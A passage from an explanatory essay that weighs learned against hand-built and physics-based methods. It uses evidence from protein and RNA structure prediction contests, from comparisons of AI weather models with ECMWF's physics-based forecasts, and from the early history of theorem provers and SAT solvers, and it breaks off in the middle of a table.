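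3. A stack of 48 blocks updates both tables. Their attention layers work like those in translation, but on table entries instead of words. Correlated mutations in the first table change the second, and the second guides attention in the first.
4. Within each block, some layers compare pairs in triangles. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart, so estimates that break this rule need correcting.
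5. A final module treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and a direction. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them over eight rounds, then sets the angles of their side chains.
6. The network feeds its result back into itself, normally three times, and estimates how far each part of the structure can be trusted.

Training compared the network's predicted coordinates with measured ones and adjusted the whole network at once. DeepMind also had an early version predict about 350,000 more structures and added the most reliable parts to the training data.

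John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaFold 2's backbone error in CASP's 2020 round was typically about 1 ångström, against 2.8 for the next-best group. Its median GDT_TS over all targets was about 92. AlphaFold 2 was a learned method, but people had designed its triangles and rigid pieces to suit molecules, much as Brooks says people designed convolutional networks to suit photographs. AlphaFold 2 also depended heavily on related sequences, and its accuracy fell sharply when the search found fewer than about 30.

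### Have protein predictions stopped improving?

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), by the CASP organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, compares the best prediction of each single protein in the last three assessed rounds. The median score passed 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022 and hardly moved in 2024, even though competitors had AlphaFold 3 by then. The organisers think that most predictions now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows.

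The evidence fits a ceiling set by experimental error better than it fits a method that has stopped improving. Poor predictions kept getting rarer, while the best ones did not improve. Predictions were also good enough for an assessor to suggest corrections to three of the experimental structures. However, the organisers infer the ceiling largely from the flat scores themselves. Comparing structures of the same proteins from independent laboratories would be a more direct test.

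Predicting the structures of single proteins isn't completely solved either. GDT_TS measures the backbone, and *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) reports that side chains, irregular regions and the effects of single mutations remain difficult, and that the success is mainly on proteins with at least a distant relative among known structures. Large proteins are also harder. In 2024, 21 of the 54 units that CASP scored had no prediction above 90, and 18 of those came from proteins of 500 amino acids or more.

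Protein complexes, groups of proteins that fit together, are a better candidate for a real plateau. In 2022 competitors applied AlphaFold's methods to them and accuracy rose sharply. Two years later the median score for contacts between the proteins was about 0.8 out of 1, only a little higher than before, and part of that gain may have come from easier targets. The organisers believe higher accuracy is possible, and CASP's announcement of the 2026 round referred to "a performance plateau". But two years is a short period, and speech recognition had a longer plateau before neural networks ended it.

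### RNA in the same contest

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself so that A pairs with U and G with C, forming short double helices. The pattern of pairs is called the *secondary structure*. The helices then pack together into a three-dimensional shape, which irregular contacts hold in place. Many RNAs carry genetic messages, but others speed up chemical reactions or switch genes on and off, and their shape is essential to those functions.

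CASP added RNA in 2022, with twelve targets. The four top-ranked groups didn't use deep learning, and the groups that used it did significantly worse. Four of the targets were artificial structures, and experts could partly work out their shapes by guessing what the designers had intended.

The 2024 round was a better test because it had 42 targets containing RNA or DNA and 65 competing groups. DeepMind had also released AlphaFold 3, which handles RNA, DNA and small molecules as well as proteins. It still uses a table of pairs, but it now builds the structure by starting from random atom positions and removing the randomness step by step, as image generators do.

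In *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025) judged predictions mainly by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. An RNA prediction that scores above 0.45 usually has the right overall fold. At least one group reached that level on 21 of the 36 single-chain targets, but 19 of those had a relative among the known structures. No prediction of a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure scored above 0.8.

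For RNA, the assessors did estimate the ceiling directly, by comparing structures of the same molecule that different laboratories had determined independently. At good resolution, these pairs agreed with scores between 0.8 and 1. Predictions still fell far short of that, and people were working hard to close the gap. The organisers' explanation for flat protein scores therefore can't account for flat RNA scores.

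The line for RNA was nearly flat. To allow for difficulty, Kretsch and colleagues measured how far the best prediction of each target beat the best available template. Without the four artificial structures, the average margin was 0.027 in earlier blind tests and 0.060 in 2024, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Automatic servers, however, went from 0.067 below the template to 0.022 above it, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. They still had not caught up with the experts.

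Human groups took the first three places. Vfold, from Shi-Jie Chen's laboratory at the University of Missouri, came first, followed by GuangzhouRNA-human and KiharaLab. CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis* ranks the best server, from the Yang laboratory in China, fourth. Twelve groups beat the AlphaFold 3 server on single chains. That server's handicaps include not searching for RNA templates.

Vfold won with a hybrid method, so its win does not show that hand-built methods beat learned ones. *Vfold Modeling of RNA Targets in CASP16*, a set of slides by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, describes physics-based modelling with help from AlphaFold 3. The team's own programs predict the base pairs, build a first three-dimensional shape using pieces of known structures, and simulate how that shape settles. The team then compares the result with AlphaFold 3's models, and agreement is a good sign. Chen's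 group had come second in 2022 without deep learning, but other groups and the targets also changed, so we can't tell from its rise to first place how much AlphaFold 3 contributed.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues call both old and new methods "woefully inadequate" for RNAs without a template. In their example, an RNA from a plant virus, the best model got nearly all the standard base pairs right but none of the six irregular ones, which are often the contacts that matter most to biologists. *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers* (2025) reports that twelve of the laboratories that had supplied targets found the predicted secondary structures accurate, but concluded that the methods could not yet predict the essential functional features.

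### Why the method did not carry over

The organisers' main explanation is a shortage of known RNA structures to learn from. The Protein Data Bank released 116 structures containing only RNA in 2024. At that rate, it would take more than 1,400 years to accumulate the 170,000 structures that AlphaFold 2 had for proteins. RNA's chemistry is also different, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say its structure may be harder to predict.

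A shortage of known structures probably doesn't fully explain why deep learning did not succeed on RNA at first, because protein networks can learn a lot from few examples. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues retrained OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, on much smaller sets of proteins. With about 10,000 protein chains, it came close to the full version early in training, and with only 1,000 its results were comparable with those of the best methods of 2018.

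The most likely explanation is that related sequences provide less useful information about RNA structure than about protein structure. When an A–U pair in an RNA helix mutates to G–C, the two positions change together, so correlated mutations reveal helices well. But other programs could already predict most helices. The contacts that hold the helices in place often produce weaker correlations, or none that a search can find. In the 2024 round, groups did better at predicting pairs that link a loop to a distant part of the chain when they had more related sequences, but more sequences made little difference for isolated pairs outside any helix.

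Two cases in that round suggest that having more related sequences would help. An RNA called OLE had no usable template, but a standard search found the equivalent of 235 distinct related sequences, and some groups predicted its overall fold correctly. Among several targets from another family, ROOL, the best prediction scored 0.376 for one with the equivalent of 281 distinct sequences and 0.284 for one with only 16, though both predicted folds were wrong. Kretsch and colleagues also note that all the ROOL sequences could have gone into one large alignment, so the automatic search had missed some data that already existed.

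Tarafder and Bhattacharya add in *RNAbpFlow* that RNA is highly flexible. A single measured structure may therefore be only one of several shapes the molecule takes, which makes both training and scoring harder.

The RNA results fit Listgarten's view that a method spreads only to fields with suitable data. RNA had a clear numerical target and a trustworthy blind test, but deep learning still fell short where structures and informative sequences were scarce. The results don't fit the stronger claim that success in one field is no evidence about the next, because AlphaFold 3 predicted RNA structures respectably and the best group in the world used it.

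### Template search and the RNA models of 2026

In February 2025 a group led from Stanford opened the problem to the public on Kaggle, a website for programming contests. More than 1,700 teams entered. They submitted programs, which the website ran on hidden targets, so no expert could adjust the answers. As a final check, the organisers ran the programs on 20 structures that became public only after entries closed.

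Ten of these targets had also gone to human experts. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that on those ten, the expert group Vfold averaged 0.507 on a measure similar to the TM-score, while the three best programs averaged 0.491, 0.425 and 0.418. With so few targets, none of the differences was statistically significant. Automatic programs had come close to the leading experts within about a year, at least on this small sample.

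The winner relied mainly on finding templates, even though recent deep-learning programs had largely dropped that approach. It used a neural network for some targets, but when the organisers later removed that part, its average score over all 20 targets rose from 0.577 to 0.593. On one large RNA, Vfold's experts scored only 0.373 although structures of related molecules were already public. Kaggle programs found a related structure automatically and scored above 0.8.

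Template search doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. People wrote the search program, but most of what it contributes comes from measured structures, and it improves whenever a laboratory adds another. It is also little help with a fold unlike any already measured. Lee and colleagues then built RNAPro, a hybrid that feeds templates, related sequences and features from another network into an open copy of AlphaFold 3. It scored 0.640 on the same 20 targets, and templates were its most important input. Its designers already knew how the earlier programs had done on those targets, so it still needs a blind test.

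Other models try to get round the shortage of data. RNAbpFlow, which two computer scientists at Virginia Tech published in June 2026, doesn't need related sequences. It takes an RNA's sequence and a list of its base pairs, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a structure. Existing programs predict the base pairs, or secondary structure, well, so it is sensible to leave that step to them. Virginia Tech's *Computer scientists develop a new AI tool that rivals AlphaFold 3* (2026) reports that RNAbpFlow got the overall structure right for 12 of 14 RNAs, compared with eight for AlphaFold 3. The result is promising, but the test was small and AlphaFold 3 was not the strongest rival available. Vfold and several other groups had beaten it in 2024. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, adds that programs using related sequences still have an advantage on larger and more complicated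 RNAs.

structRFM, from the University of Science and Technology of China, instead makes more use of sequences whose shapes nobody has measured. Its developers trained it on about 21 million RNA sequences, each with a secondary structure that a computer had predicted. Zhou (2026), in *中国科研团队发布开源核糖核酸序列基础模型*, reports that adding its output to a three-dimensional predictor improved the results, and that it held up well on secondary structure in newly released RNA families. This is a way round the shortage of measured structures, but the training pairs can also pass on the mistakes of the programs that labelled them.

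Miao and Westhof (2026), in *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era*, urge caution about any such result. They help run RNA-Puzzles, a blind test that dates from about 2010, and want it to guard against data leakage and to report results separately for targets with and without a known relative. Otherwise a program that copies known structures well could appear able to predict new folds.

### Antibodies and drug molecules

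Antibodies are an intermediate case. They are proteins, so the networks have plenty of structures to learn from, but predicting how an antibody binds its target is much harder than predicting the structure of either molecule alone. Most proteins that work together have evolved together for millions of years, which leaves correlated mutations in their sequences. An immune system makes a new antibody within weeks, so the antibody and its target have no such correlations. AlphaFold predicts this binding poorly, as we would expect if related sequences are as important as the RNA results suggest.

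Physics helped the best group on these targets in 2024, kozakovvajda, which is named after Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda. The group started with *docking*, in which a program holds one molecule still, tries an enormous number of positions for the other, and scores how well their surfaces and charges fit. It then refined the candidates with versions of AlphaFold. According to Abriata and Dal Peraro, it significantly outperformed other groups, including one that ran AlphaFold 3 many times. But there were only eight targets, and scores were still poor on three. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success came from the docking.

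More training data has brought modest gains. *SeedFold* expanded its training set 147-fold, largely with predicted structures. In its developers' own comparison, the full model found an acceptable antibody position in 53.2% of cases, against 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. A second version from the same team reached only 46.9%, so the design of the network seems to matter about as much as the extra data.

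Deep learning did win on drug-like molecules. Drug companies gave CASP four sets of unpublished structures, mostly of small molecules bound to an enzyme called autotaxin, and competitors had to predict where each molecule would sit. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 for comparison, and it beat every participating group. It also comfortably beat AutoDock Vina, a popular docking program with a hand-designed scoring formula, though most of that gap came from one of the four sets.

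AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 ångström. Developers of such software usually count an error of 2.5 as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing which compound to make next would want about 1. Roughly half the predictions met that stricter standard. The test was also fairly easy, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the archive already contained many similar molecules. The organisers cite a separate study in which performance fell sharply on unfamiliar complexes.

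Good positions also didn't lead to good estimates of how tightly the molecules bind, which is what drug designers most want to know. CASP scored these estimates with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The reported value was 0.42, which, ignoring ties, means ranking the stronger of two molecules first about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving competitors the measured structures didn't help, so the problem was in predicting binding strength from structure.

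### The 2026 round

CASP designed its 17th round around these weaknesses. It made immune complexes a separate category and asked for RNAs without known relatives. By early June, CASP had registered 269 groups and released 35 RNA targets, and RNAbpFlow's developers were planning to enter an improved version.

The results came out around the opening of the conference in Rome on 30 November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins, for protein complexes overall and for immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra related sequences, runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best of their structures. It also ranked first among servers for complexes of protein with RNA or DNA.

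The announcement came from the supercomputer centre itself and gives placings without scores. A first place in immune complexes could mean that the problem is close to solved, or that this team did best when every team did badly. The announcement gives no placing for RNA structures on their own. It therefore doesn't overturn the 2024 verdict on either problem. Evidence that could do so would come from the best scores on RNAs without templates, compared with those of 2024, and from the share of immune complexes that any team predicted accurately.

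### Can general-purpose AI do the job?

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026), which appeared three days after the conference opened, tested the most demanding kind of carry-over, in which a system built for other work takes on protein structure. Zheng and colleagues gave targets from the 2024 round to 12 coding agents (language models that write and run their own programs) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents had a fixed amount of time and could not use AlphaFold or any other auxiliary neural network.

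The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures. That is well below AlphaFold 3, but would have been remarkable for a general-purpose program a few years earlier. Agents came near AlphaFold 3's accuracy when a close template existed, but scored less than half as much when a search found none. Like the Kaggle winner, they were good at finding and adapting known structures.

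Without the databases, the best average was 24.1, not much more than unrelated structures get by chance. This suggests that the agents depended on looking things up during the test. Ouyang's worry about memorised proteins applies here too, because the answers to the 2024 contest had been public for some time, but agents that had memorised these structures should have scored much higher.

The agents also lacked a good way to judge their own work. Zheng and colleagues found that Rosetta's energy score and a traditional physics-based one were both barely better than guessing at picking the better of two attempts by the same agent. Learned confidence estimates do this far better, at least for the network's own models. In CASP's 2024 round, competitors had to choose the best from about 8,000 AlphaFold models of each protein. Choosing by AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores typically gave a model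 that scored only about 0.02 below the best one, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

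## Do physics-based weather models keep improving, and do learned ones beat them?

Weather forecasting is the strongest case for the claim that simulators keep improving. Meteorologists have scored physics-based models against the actual weather for decades. In 2021, weather scientists were still debating whether learned models could succeed, but meteorologists can now score both kinds of model on the same days. A forecast issued in real time is also a blind test, because nobody can train a model on weather that hasn't happened yet.

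Much of the evidence comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that runs both kinds of model. Its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), is the usual benchmark. "Medium range" here means up to 15 days ahead.

### How a physics-based forecast works

A forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere, which nobody can measure completely. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave gaps, and their readings contain errors. *Data assimilation* deals with both problems by using new observations to correct the model's previous short forecast. For a single temperature, this amounts to a weighted average:

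corrected value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

The weight K is the forecast's error variance divided by the sum of the forecast's and the observation's error variances. Suppose the forecast is 20°C with an error variance of 1, and a station reports 23°C with an error variance of 2. Then K is 1/3 and the corrected value is 21°C. ECMWF does this for the whole globe at once. It looks for the starting state from which the model best reproduces several hours of observations without moving too far from the earlier forecast. Meteorologists call the result an *analysis*.

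The model then divides the atmosphere into cells, which in the IFS are about 9 km across and stacked in 137 layers. It uses the equations for how air, heat and moisture move to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a cell, so people have to design simplified formulas for them.

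Small errors in the analysis grow quickly because the atmosphere is chaotic. Since 1992, ECMWF has therefore also run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states (Kocsis and Baran, 2026, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*). If 10 out of 50 forecasts produce a heatwave, the estimated chance of one is 20%.

### Four decades of gains

Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated in *Nature* in 2015 that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast was then as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

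The gains have continued. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that the share of the ensemble's temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. The error in three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone position also fell to a record low of just under 150 km. Some years' weather is easier to predict than others', so ECMWF forecasts the same days with an old version of its model that it no longer changes. Relative to that version, the cyclone forecasts had been roughly level for a few years, so an easier season explains part of the new low. The comparison also confirms that the IFS as a whole is still improving.

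An upgrade in November 2024 brought the largest improvement in forecast skill in over a decade, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* describes it more specifically as the largest gain from a single upgrade since 2011 in ensemble forecasts of conditions high above the ground, and puts the improvement in medium-range scores outside the tropics at several percent. ECMWF's advisory committee compared it only with an upgrade "several years ago".

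Among other changes, the upgrade let the IFS use temperature readings from weather stations in its main analysis and changed how the ensemble represents model uncertainty. In northern winters, errors in forecasts of temperature near the ground fell by 11% one day ahead but only 2% ten days ahead. Rain forecasts improved by 0.5–1%, and forecasts of cloud and humidity hardly changed.

This is better evidence of steady improvement than exists for any expert system. The IFS's maintainers usually upgrade it once or twice a year, mostly for small gains, and test each version on the same kind of task. But it supports the claim of steady improvement only for simulators, and the gains come from more observations and faster computers as well as better formulas.

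### How learned models forecast the weather

The learned models train mainly on ERA5, a continuous, consistent record of the global atmosphere. ECMWF made this *reanalysis* by running one version of its assimilation system over decades of old observations. A network receives the weather at one moment and learns to predict it some hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 rounds.

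GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, works this way. It was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2019 and predicts six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at 37 heights, plus five at the surface (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*). Huawei's Pangu-Weather combines four networks that step forward by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. FuXi, from a team in Shanghai, uses three, each tuned for a different part of a 15-day forecast. Each of these models gives a single forecast.

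DeepMind's GenCast, by contrast, produces an ensemble. Like AlphaFold 3, it starts from random noise, and different noise leads to a different possible state of the atmosphere. DeepMind's newer WeatherNext 2 produces different forecasts by making random changes inside the network instead.

ECMWF built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). A version that gives a single forecast went into regular service in February 2025, and an ensemble version followed in July. Kocsis and Baran report that it runs ten times as fast as the IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

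### ECMWF's comparison for 2025

AIFS beat the IFS on most measures in its first year. Haiden and Chevallier report that its medium-range errors were typically 5–15% lower, both near the ground and higher up. For rain, the improvement was about 10%, equivalent to forecasting half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. These gains look at least as large as those from the best IFS upgrade in over a decade, and they are in addition to the gains from that upgrade.

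AIFS also predicted tropical cyclone tracks much better than the IFS did, but it made the storms too weak, so its intensity errors were generally larger. Its 31 km grid is too coarse to show details that the IFS shows at 9 km. ECMWF still considers the IFS indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the oceans and land.

Older learned models have started to fall behind. Haiden and colleagues found that the IFS had become slightly better than Pangu-Weather at forecasting conditions high above the ground, and that the lead of learned models tends to shrink unless someone retrains them on recent data. This doesn't show that learned methods plateau while simulators improve, because nobody is still working on these older models. The frozen physics-based model that ECMWF uses for comparison falls behind for the same reason.

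A better hint of levelling off is that AIFS, the newer model, produced a single forecast only about as accurate as GraphCast's at those heights. ECMWF's committee also noted a small drop in the skill of AIFS and several other learned models over the previous year, which could mean that they needed retraining or that the weather was harder to predict. These figures predate ECMWF's upgrades to both the IFS and AIFS, which went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

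### Can learned models predict record-breaking weather?

Warnings are most valuable in extreme weather, but average errors mostly reflect ordinary days. For *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used ERA5 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in each small square of land for each calendar month over the years 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. The 2020 cases included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can account for many of these, because each square counts separately at each time.

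One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smaller error at nearly all lead times. The learned models forecast too few records, and the further the weather went past the old record, the more they underestimated it.

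Zhang and colleagues think the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in their training data. In their view, a network interpolates between past examples, while the laws of physics also hold in conditions nobody has recorded. Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved, pointed out that the three learned models belonged to an "older generation".

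In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. A network trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather.

Suppose that Friday's temperature is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C, and that the record is 38°C. The average forecast is 35°C. It is always wrong by 5 degrees, and it never predicts a record. Now take a single physics-based run that is equally likely to give 30°C or 40°C, independently of what the weather does. It is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 degrees the other half, so its typical (root mean square) error is

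√(½ × 0² + ½ × 10²) ≈ 7.1

The single run has the larger error but predicts a record half the time. Both forecasts come from the same knowledge of the weather.

An ensemble can represent that knowledge as a 50% chance of a record. The *Brier score* rates such forecasts by averaging (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The ensemble scores 0.25, while the average forecast and the single run both score 0.5.

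In the same example, the average forecast is wrong by 5 degrees on the 40-degree days alone, which is still less than the single run's typical error of 7.1. Averaging can therefore explain why the learned models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors when records were broken. HRES must have had some other advantage, which may have been better information or a tendency to forecast extremes. A model that always forecast 40°C would have no error on the days that reached 40°C, even though it would be useless on the rest. Scoring only the extreme days therefore rewards a model for predicting extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*.

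Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. First, they compared HRES with a version of GraphCast adapted to ECMWF's operational analyses, using only cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. They also shifted the forecasts up and down to trade missed records against false alarms. When both models caught the same share of records, HRES gave fewer false alarms. Averaging alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

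A more serious problem is that the result can depend on which data count as the true weather. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues judged the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analyses. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison for forecasts two days ahead, on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. On heat and cold records, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when judged against ERA5, but larger errors when judged against the operational analyses. Zhang and colleagues had also found HRES ahead in a separate test against those analyses. For wind records, HRES had the smaller errors against both references, so the case for physics-based models is strongest there.

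Biegert and colleagues measured how much useful information each single forecast contained. They converted the forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method, which assumes only that a higher forecast should mean a higher expected outcome. After this conversion, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable they tested, including rain and air pressure, at every lead time. They fitted the conversion to the same 2020 data they scored, so the result shows what the forecasts could have offered rather than what a forecaster would have achieved at the time. In a follow-up test on 2022, with every model starting from the same analyses, HRES did best at short range.

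### Learned ensembles against the IFS ensemble

Wessel and colleagues then compared ensemble forecasts of temperature over land in 2022 from WeatherNext 2, GenCast and the IFS, all starting from ECMWF's operational analyses. A heat record was again a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place and month, but here the maximum was also specific to the hour of the day. Weather services usually correct a raw ensemble before using it, so the team also tested a corrected IFS. The correction adjusts the ensemble's average and spread based on how past forecasts compared with what happened.

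| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the raw IFS, 72 hours ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS | – | 39–45% |
| Corrected IFS | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover forecasts from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Learned ensembles seem to handle record heat better than Zhang and colleagues expected. They had expected the ensembles to have similar trouble with records to the single-forecast models, because both train on the same data. One reason for the difference may be that the training data cover the whole globe, so they can include temperatures that would be a record elsewhere. The 40-degree day that broke records in London in 2022, for example, would be ordinary in Baghdad.

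The simple correction closed more than half of the gap in the Brier score and all of the gap in the share of records that every ensemble member missed, but it did so partly by predicting too many records. The test covered only heat in a single year, and ECMWF has since refined the IFS ensemble's grid from 18 km to 9 km.

The choice of reference data affected this test too. ERA5 contained about 623,000 record-breaking cases for 2022 and the operational analyses about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the IFS beat both learned ensembles on heat records 72 hours ahead but lost at 84 hours. They therefore also tested the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. On those measurements, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the raw IFS at 72 hours and GenCast was 7% better, with larger leads at 84 hours. These leads were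 all much smaller than the headline figures.

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the test to cold and wind, using four learned ensembles. Measured against ERA5, all four beat the IFS two days ahead, by 18–34% on heat records and 34–41% on cold records. Ten days ahead, their leads shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the four also beat the IFS on wind records two days ahead, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Measured against the operational analyses instead, the three models that were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it mostly did worse than the IFS on heat records.

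Much of the gain on heat came from fewer false alarms. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement two days ahead came from cases where no record was broken. When a record was broken, its forecasts were slightly worse than the IFS's. Fewer false alarms are valuable because people stop heeding warnings that are often wrong, but they don't show that a model can predict how hot an unprecedented day will be. There is also little evidence on the most extreme days, since only 28 cases exceeded the old heat record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation.

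Which method looks best at predicting heat records depends partly on the statistical correction applied to its forecasts, and a correction can improve forecasts overall while making them worse for records. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, found that a standard correction cut WeatherNext 2's overall temperature error from 0.964 to 0.687 degrees. But the raw ensemble predicted 0.37 times as many heat records as occurred, and the corrected one predicted 1.97 times as many. For the IFS, correction raised this ratio from 1.09 to 2.81. With a learned correction designed for extremes, Pangu-Weather's forecasts predicted 1.07 times as many records as occurred.

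Learned ensembles still seem to be improving. In Wessel and colleagues' test of three-day forecasts, GenCast's overall temperature error was 17% lower than the raw IFS's, and that of the newer WeatherNext 2 was 25% lower. WeatherNext 2's error was therefore about 10% lower than GenCast's. A single improvement is too little evidence to rule out a later plateau.

### Wind at weather stations

Kocsis and Baran found a case where the physics-based ensemble forecast wind better than the learned one. They compared operational forecasts from the physics-based IFS and the learned AIFS with wind measurements at 9,246 stations around the world, between mid-September and the end of November 2025. The raw AIFS ensemble was about 4% worse than the raw IFS ensemble at every lead time from 1 to 15 days. Both did worse than a simple baseline made from each station's 50 most recent measurements.

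A station on a ridge or behind a row of trees can have very different wind from the average over its grid square, and the IFS's finer grid may give it an advantage there. Kocsis and Baran therefore corrected both ensembles, using the forecasts and measurements of the previous 60 days. One of their methods replaces the raw ensemble with a bell-shaped curve, cut off at zero because wind speed can't be negative. The curve's centre μ and width σ come from the ensemble's mean m and variance s²:

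μ = a + b²m and σ² = c² + d²s²

For each station, an algorithm chooses the values of a, b, c and d that would have made the curve fit recent measurements best. With this correction, both ensembles beat the baseline up to 11 days ahead. The IFS's lead over AIFS shrank and was statistically significant only for the first four days and on day 15. AIFS was slightly ahead from day 5 to day 12, but chance could explain the difference. Most of AIFS's disadvantage therefore seems to have come from consistent local errors, which a few weeks of measurements can reveal, rather than from failing to predict how the weather would develop.

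The result conflicts with ECMWF's own finding that AIFS was better for wind near the ground. The committee noted that AIFS's advantage was larger over flat land, so the choice of stations may explain part of the disagreement. The season may matter too, since Kocsis and Baran scored only 79 days.

### What learned forecasts still take from physics

If weather services switched off the IFS because a learned model beat it with far less computing power, most learned models would at present lose their starting point. AIFS begins each forecast from the same operational analysis as the IFS, and making that analysis requires a physics-based model. ERA5, the main training data, also came from an earlier version of the IFS. Although the AIFS network is learned, the whole process from observations to forecast combines learned and physics-based methods.

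The 2026 upgrade of the IFS showed this dependence by changing the analyses enough to affect AIFS. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* describes several ways the AIFS developers tried adapting the training to limit the damage. ECMWF (2026) expects that future IFS upgrades will very probably require an AIFS upgrade too.

The learned models depend on the IFS's data assimilation, so it is hard to credit either kind of model with all of the progress. When the IFS's developers find a way to use more observations, the learned models can start from a better estimate of the state of the atmosphere. A comparison between AIFS and the IFS therefore measures how well each forecasts from a given starting state, and leaves out the assimilation they share.

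That division of labour may not last. Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations are emerging. If such models match AIFS without starting from a physics-based analysis, learned methods will have taken over the assimilation as well. But any that were trained on ERA5 would still depend partly on the IFS, which was used to produce ERA5.

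## What happened in mathematics, where hand-built provers had a fifty-year lead?

A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check it if someone writes out every step. This made mathematics an early target for hand-built programs. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program proving theorems in logic, and by 1959 Herbert Gelernter had one at IBM proving theorems in school geometry. Such *automated theorem provers* apply written rules of inference until they find a chain of steps from the assumptions to the conclusion. In 1996 William McCune's prover EQP settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since the 1930s. Machine learning produced nothing comparable for nearly three more decades.

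### SAT solvers kept getting better

*SAT solvers*, a narrower kind of program, have the best record of improvement. A SAT solver takes a list of conditions such as "a or not b" and looks for true or false values for the variables that satisfy every condition. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, and mathematicians use them on problems that reduce to a huge number of cases. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used one to produce a 200-terabyte proof that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue gives the same colour to some a, b and c with a² + b² = c².

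A hundred variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations, so a solver can't try them all. It guesses a value for one variable, follows the consequences, and guesses again. The solvers of the early 1990s backed up when they reached a contradiction. Later ones also work out which guesses caused it. If "x is true" and "y is true" together cause a contradiction, the solver adds the condition "not x or not y" and never makes that pair of guesses again, whatever the values of the other variables. Researchers call this clause learning, but it is ordinary logical deduction about one problem, so a SAT solver is still a hand-built method.

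Faster computers explain only part of the progress since then. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested old and new solvers on the same 200 problems, using one computer from 1999 and one from 2019, with 15 minutes per problem.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
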